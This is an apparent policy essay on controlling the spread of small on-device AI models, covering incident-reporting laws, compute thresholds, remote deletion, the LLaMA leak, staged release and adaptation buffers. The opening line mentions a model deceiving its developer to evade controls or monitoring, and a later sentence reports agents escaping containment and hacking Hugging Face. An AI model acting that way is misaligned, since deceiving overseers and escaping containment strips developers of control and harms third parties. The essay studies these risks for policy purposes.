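- Outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

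A developer doesn't have to report an incident if it discovers a dangerous ability after release but before anyone has used that ability, or if its model's weights leak without injuring anybody. The EU code, however, would require it to report a theft of weights within five days, even if nobody is injured.

When OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, California concluded that the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

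### Why a small model may be exempt

SB 53 and the EU's rules were both designed for the largest models, and a 4 GB model may fall outside them. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk", which puts it under the EU's strictest rules.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models of 2025 on about 36 trillion tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that amounts to

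6 × 8 billion × 36 trillion = 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

This is about a sixth of the EU threshold and less than 2 percent of California's. The developer would have to train the model on about 2,000 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

The answer could change if the small model came from a large one. California counts the original training run plus any later changes the developer makes to the model, so a compressed version of a very large model would probably qualify. If the developer trains a new small model on a large model's answers, it is unclear whether the large model's training counts, because the definition doesn't mention this common way of making small models.

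The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. But the experts who led the code's drafting expected the strictest rules to cover only 5 to 15 companies, whose models match or exceed the most advanced ones. A phone model could be far better than any earlier phone model and still be less capable than the most advanced models.

California's legislature noted in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation. For now, the law encourages developers to report incidents involving such models but doesn't require it. By January 2027, the state's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to change the law's definitions.

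New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most powerful models, and these laws include incident reporting (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California is still making important choices about how to implement its own law, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026).

### Who can stop what

The company that delivers a model has the most control over it. Google can stop offering Gemini Nano to more copies of Chrome, switch off the features that use it, and have the browser delete the file, as Chrome already does when a disk is nearly full. Apple could do the same with its own models, and neither company would need anyone else's permission.

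Switching a model off is faster than deleting it and easier to reverse, so a vendor that isn't yet sure about a problem can disable the model first and investigate afterwards. But disabling the model leaves its file on the disk. Unless the vendor has encrypted the weights, an owner or an attacker can copy them to another folder and load them with a different program, so pushing an unprotected file to 100 million devices in effect publishes the weights.

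Deletion would also miss some devices. If an instruction to delete the model spread as fast as Chrome's updates did in 2009, 3 percent of active copies would not have received it after three weeks. With 100 million active devices, that would leave the model on 3 million, plus some computers that people seldom use.

A site such as Hugging Face can remove a model's page within minutes of deciding to. This stops new downloads from that page but doesn't delete the file from computers that already have it. Other users may have uploaded compressed versions under their own names, as volunteers did with tens of thousands of conversions of Qwen. The site would have to find all these copies while people uploaded new ones, and other sites might not cooperate.

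App stores can stop offering an app that contains the model, and Apple and Google can disable apps that people have already installed. These measures cover people who received the model inside an ordinary app, but not those who run it on a PC with a program such as llama.cpp.

Governments mostly have to work through these companies. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). It can demand documents and access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Withdrawing a model stops further supply, and a recall is meant to take existing copies out of use. The AI Office prefers to start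 with "technical compliance dialogues", which suit a model that spreads over months better than one that spreads within days.

California has no comparable power. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, under which companies building the most powerful models would have needed a way to shut them down promptly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Even that bill would have covered only copies the developer controlled. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on subjects including kill switches and wider incident reporting, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). A kill switch would work for a model on a company's servers and might work for one inside Chrome, but it would not work for a bare file of weights, because there is nothing in the file to switch off.

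### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a torrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. Torrents use peer-to-peer sharing, so no central server held the only copy. Meta asked websites to take down copies and links, but people kept sharing the files.

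Soon after the leak, in March, Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which rounded the weights to 4 bits and ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. That model had about 7 billion parameters, so its 4-bit weights took up roughly 3.5 GB, close to the size of the file considered here.

Meta had tried to limit access, but each approved researcher received the complete file, and any one of them could release it to everyone. If 1,000 people receive a file and each has a 0.1 percent chance of passing it on, the chance that it leaks is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or 63 percent. Letting researchers use the model on the developer's own machines avoids handing out the file, though it limits what they can examine.

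The leak caused no known large-scale harm, and it prompted much useful work on small models. In July, Meta openly released the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for research and commercial use. The leak is evidence about how well a developer can control the spread of a model, but it provides little evidence about how dangerous that spread could be, because LLaMA was weak by today's standards. It also doesn't show that the model reached a mass audience, since the files were of little use to people who didn't know how to run them.

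### Deleting malware from private computers

The FBI's operation against PlugX is an example of a government removing software from private computers without first asking the owners. According to the Justice Department, hackers backed by the Chinese government had used PlugX since at least 2014 to control computers and steal information. Most owners of the infected computers didn't know it was there. The dates below come from the department and Courthouse News.

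- **September 2023:** The French security company Sekoia finds the server that controls the malware.
- **July 2024:** French police have taken control of the hackers' infrastructure.
- **August 2024:** A US court issues the first of nine warrants for deleting PlugX from American computers.
- **3 January 2025:** The last warrant expires. The FBI has removed PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks.

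The whole effort took about 16 months, but a larger one would not necessarily take proportionally longer, because one command can go to many machines. Most of the time before the first deletion was spent gaining control of the server, testing the command and obtaining permission. The FBI checked that the command would not affect the computers' normal functions or collect their contents. These checks would be even more important with 100 million devices, more than 23,000 times as many as the FBI cleaned in the United States.

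PlugX was also unusually easy to delete because a server could send it a command to delete itself. A file of weights is only a list of numbers, so unless the program that uses it accepts remote commands, somebody would have to search the device for it. A search for an exact copy would miss a version whose weights a volunteer had rounded differently, because almost every byte would have changed.

The legal basis would be harder to reuse than the technique. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the US Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has allowed one judge to authorise remote searches of hacked computers in many districts at once. It covers investigations of computer crime in which someone has damaged the machines without permission. A computer whose owner downloaded an open-weight model under a valid licence has not been hacked, and the owner has probably committed no crime. Deleting the model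 against the owner's wishes would almost certainly require a new law.

### Testing and staged access before release

Since removal is slow and incomplete, the most reliable measures are those taken before the weights leave the developer. The EU code requires a full assessment of systemic risks before a covered model goes on the market. If the risks are unacceptable, the developer must hold the model back, restrict it or reduce the risks, then assess it again.

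Tests of a downloadable model should include a version without safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train that behaviour away, so a developer that tests only the version with safeguards will underestimate what people can do with the model. The EU code already calls for giving outside evaluators the most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards.

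Outsiders may still learn the results too late. SB 53 lets a developer publish its safety summary on release day. Under the EU code, the AI Office may agree to receive the full risk report up to 15 business days after release if it gets an interim report without delay. A full-speed push would be over within those three weeks or so.

Staged access reduces the damage from problems that tests miss. The EU code's examples include letting only vetted users send requests to the model, expanding access gradually, and not publishing the weights at first. A cautious developer of a small model could start with the step that is easiest to undo and end with the hardest, first running the model on its own servers, then putting it on a small share of devices, then on all eligible ones, and finally publishing the weights.

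The small share of devices that gets the model first has to be large enough to reveal rare problems. Suppose, for illustration, that one device in a million has a serious problem each day, and only one in a hundred of those problems is reported. A release to one million devices would then produce an average of one report every 100 days.

- With 7 million devices, there are 7 problems a day and 210 in a month, which lead to about 2 reports.
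- With 70,000 devices, there are about 2 problems in a month and probably no reports.
- With 560 million devices, there are 560 problems a day and more than 5 reports.

A month-long test on 1 percent of devices would therefore probably catch a problem of this kind, but by a small margin. A full release would reveal it on the first day, but by then it would have exposed 80 times as many devices as the test. The vendor would also have to activate the model during the test, not just deliver it.

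### The adaptation buffer

Testing and staging can delay one developer's model, but others will eventually produce something similar. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple model. Money buys computing power, and algorithms turn that power into performance:

performance = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(investment))

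Here f<sub>h</sub> is the amount of computation that a given sum of money buys, and f<sub>a</sub> is the performance that algorithms get from that computation. As both improve over time, any fixed level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. The same budget also buys better performance, so the biggest spenders usually stay ahead and encounter new abilities first, including dangerous ones.

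The amount of computation a dollar buys on AI hardware doubled about every two years, and the amount that image-recognition algorithms needed halved every nine months. If both trends continue, the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance will halve roughly every 6.5 months (1 ÷ (1/24 + 1/9)). At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $1 million after about 3.6 years.

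Pilz and colleagues give a separate example with a similar result. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. Language models may follow a different trend. These are also training costs, so they show how soon more developers could make such a model, but not when it would fit on a phone.

Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious or careless people a "critical period". They want governments to use this time to learn from the leading developers what is coming and to prepare defences. Publishing a model's weights ends the period at once, so they recommend that only responsible researchers get access to the weights.

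Helen Toner develops the same idea in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calling it an "adaptation buffer". The buffer is the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and when it is widely available. Toner argues that trying to stop the ability from ever spreading is the wrong goal, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

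Developers can extend the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can extend it by improving their forecasts so that preparation starts earlier. If researchers forecast an ability six months before the best models have it, and phone models acquire it 18 months after the best models do, defenders have two years to prepare.

Toner suggests ways to use that time, but claims no expertise in cybersecurity or biosecurity. To prepare for cyberattacks, for example, defenders could train the operators of power grids and other essential services, build the best models' abilities into widely used security software, and plan for recovery. To prepare for biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and develop vaccines and drugs that work against many diseases. None of these measures requires knowing who has a copy of the model.

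Both proposals include using stronger models to defend against weaker ones, which should work best for software. A company with a better model can look for security flaws before attackers find them with a model small enough to run on a phone. But the flaws also have to be fixed, and organisations had not fixed 12 percent of urgent flaws after 90 days. Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields may favour attackers even when defenders have better models. For example, a very good protein model might still not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design.

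The buffer could also fail in the case considered here, where a new algorithm makes small models far better all at once. It exists because large models normally acquire an ability one to two years before phone-sized ones do, and such an algorithm could shorten this lag to a few months or less. Toner acknowledges that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, and that a short buffer might not be enough to prevent disaster.

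Defences that work against many kinds of attack are therefore worth building before anyone knows which model will make them necessary. Faster patching and better disease monitoring would be useful even if no such algorithm appeared. They would also help against an attacker with a single copy, which none of the other measures described here would do once the weights are public.

### The costs of control

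*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons not to rely on limiting the spread of AI. Every measure that slows a dangerous model also slows a useful one, and such limits become less feasible as more developers can build advanced models. It also recommends reducing the harm that a given amount of spread would cause.

Open weights particularly help research and defence. Independent researchers can examine a model without asking its developer, as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge, and can repeat each other's tests on an identical copy. A hospital can use a model without sending patients' records to another company. Volunteers who maintain free software can look for flaws in their own code without paying for a large model. Restricting access to vetted institutions would make many of these people wait, and some attackers would still get the model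 by stealing it or buying a stolen copy.

A month's delay does far less harm than a permanent restriction. People wait a little longer for a feature, and the vendor may lose some customers to a faster rival. For a model far more capable than anything phones have run before, that is a reasonable sacrifice to find a serious fault while 7 million devices have the model instead of 500 million. The case for holding back open weights for years is weaker, because the lost benefits of openness keep adding up while the protection fades.

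Remote deletion has a different drawback, since it gives someone else power over a device that its owner has paid for. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindle e-readers after learning that the seller had no right to publish the book. Amazon refunded the price, but customers still objected to losing a book they had bought, and the company later apologised.

Governments can misuse the power to delete software from people's devices. In the PlugX operation, the FBI deleted malware without warning the owners first, because the hackers might have reacted, and told them afterward through their internet providers, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*. TechTarget calls such operations common practice. The secrecy did little harm because few people would want to keep spyware, but many would want to keep a language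 model they had chosen. A system that could find and delete that model could also find and delete a banned book or a private messaging app.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that measures to limit the spread of AI models need strong justification. It compares them with efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, which have taken international inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those efforts worked as well as they did partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Copying a public 4 GB file requires no scarce material, so enforcement would have to extend to private phones and computers.

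A deletion system would also be a security risk. An attacker who took it over could erase other files, and a badly tested command could disable the devices it was meant to protect, as CrowdStrike's update did. These dangers are smaller if a vendor can delete only the model it delivered, tells owners what it has removed and why, and sends the command in stages. Such a system would cover the fastest scenario, in which a vendor pushes the model to devices at full speed, but it would not reach copies that people had chosen to download.
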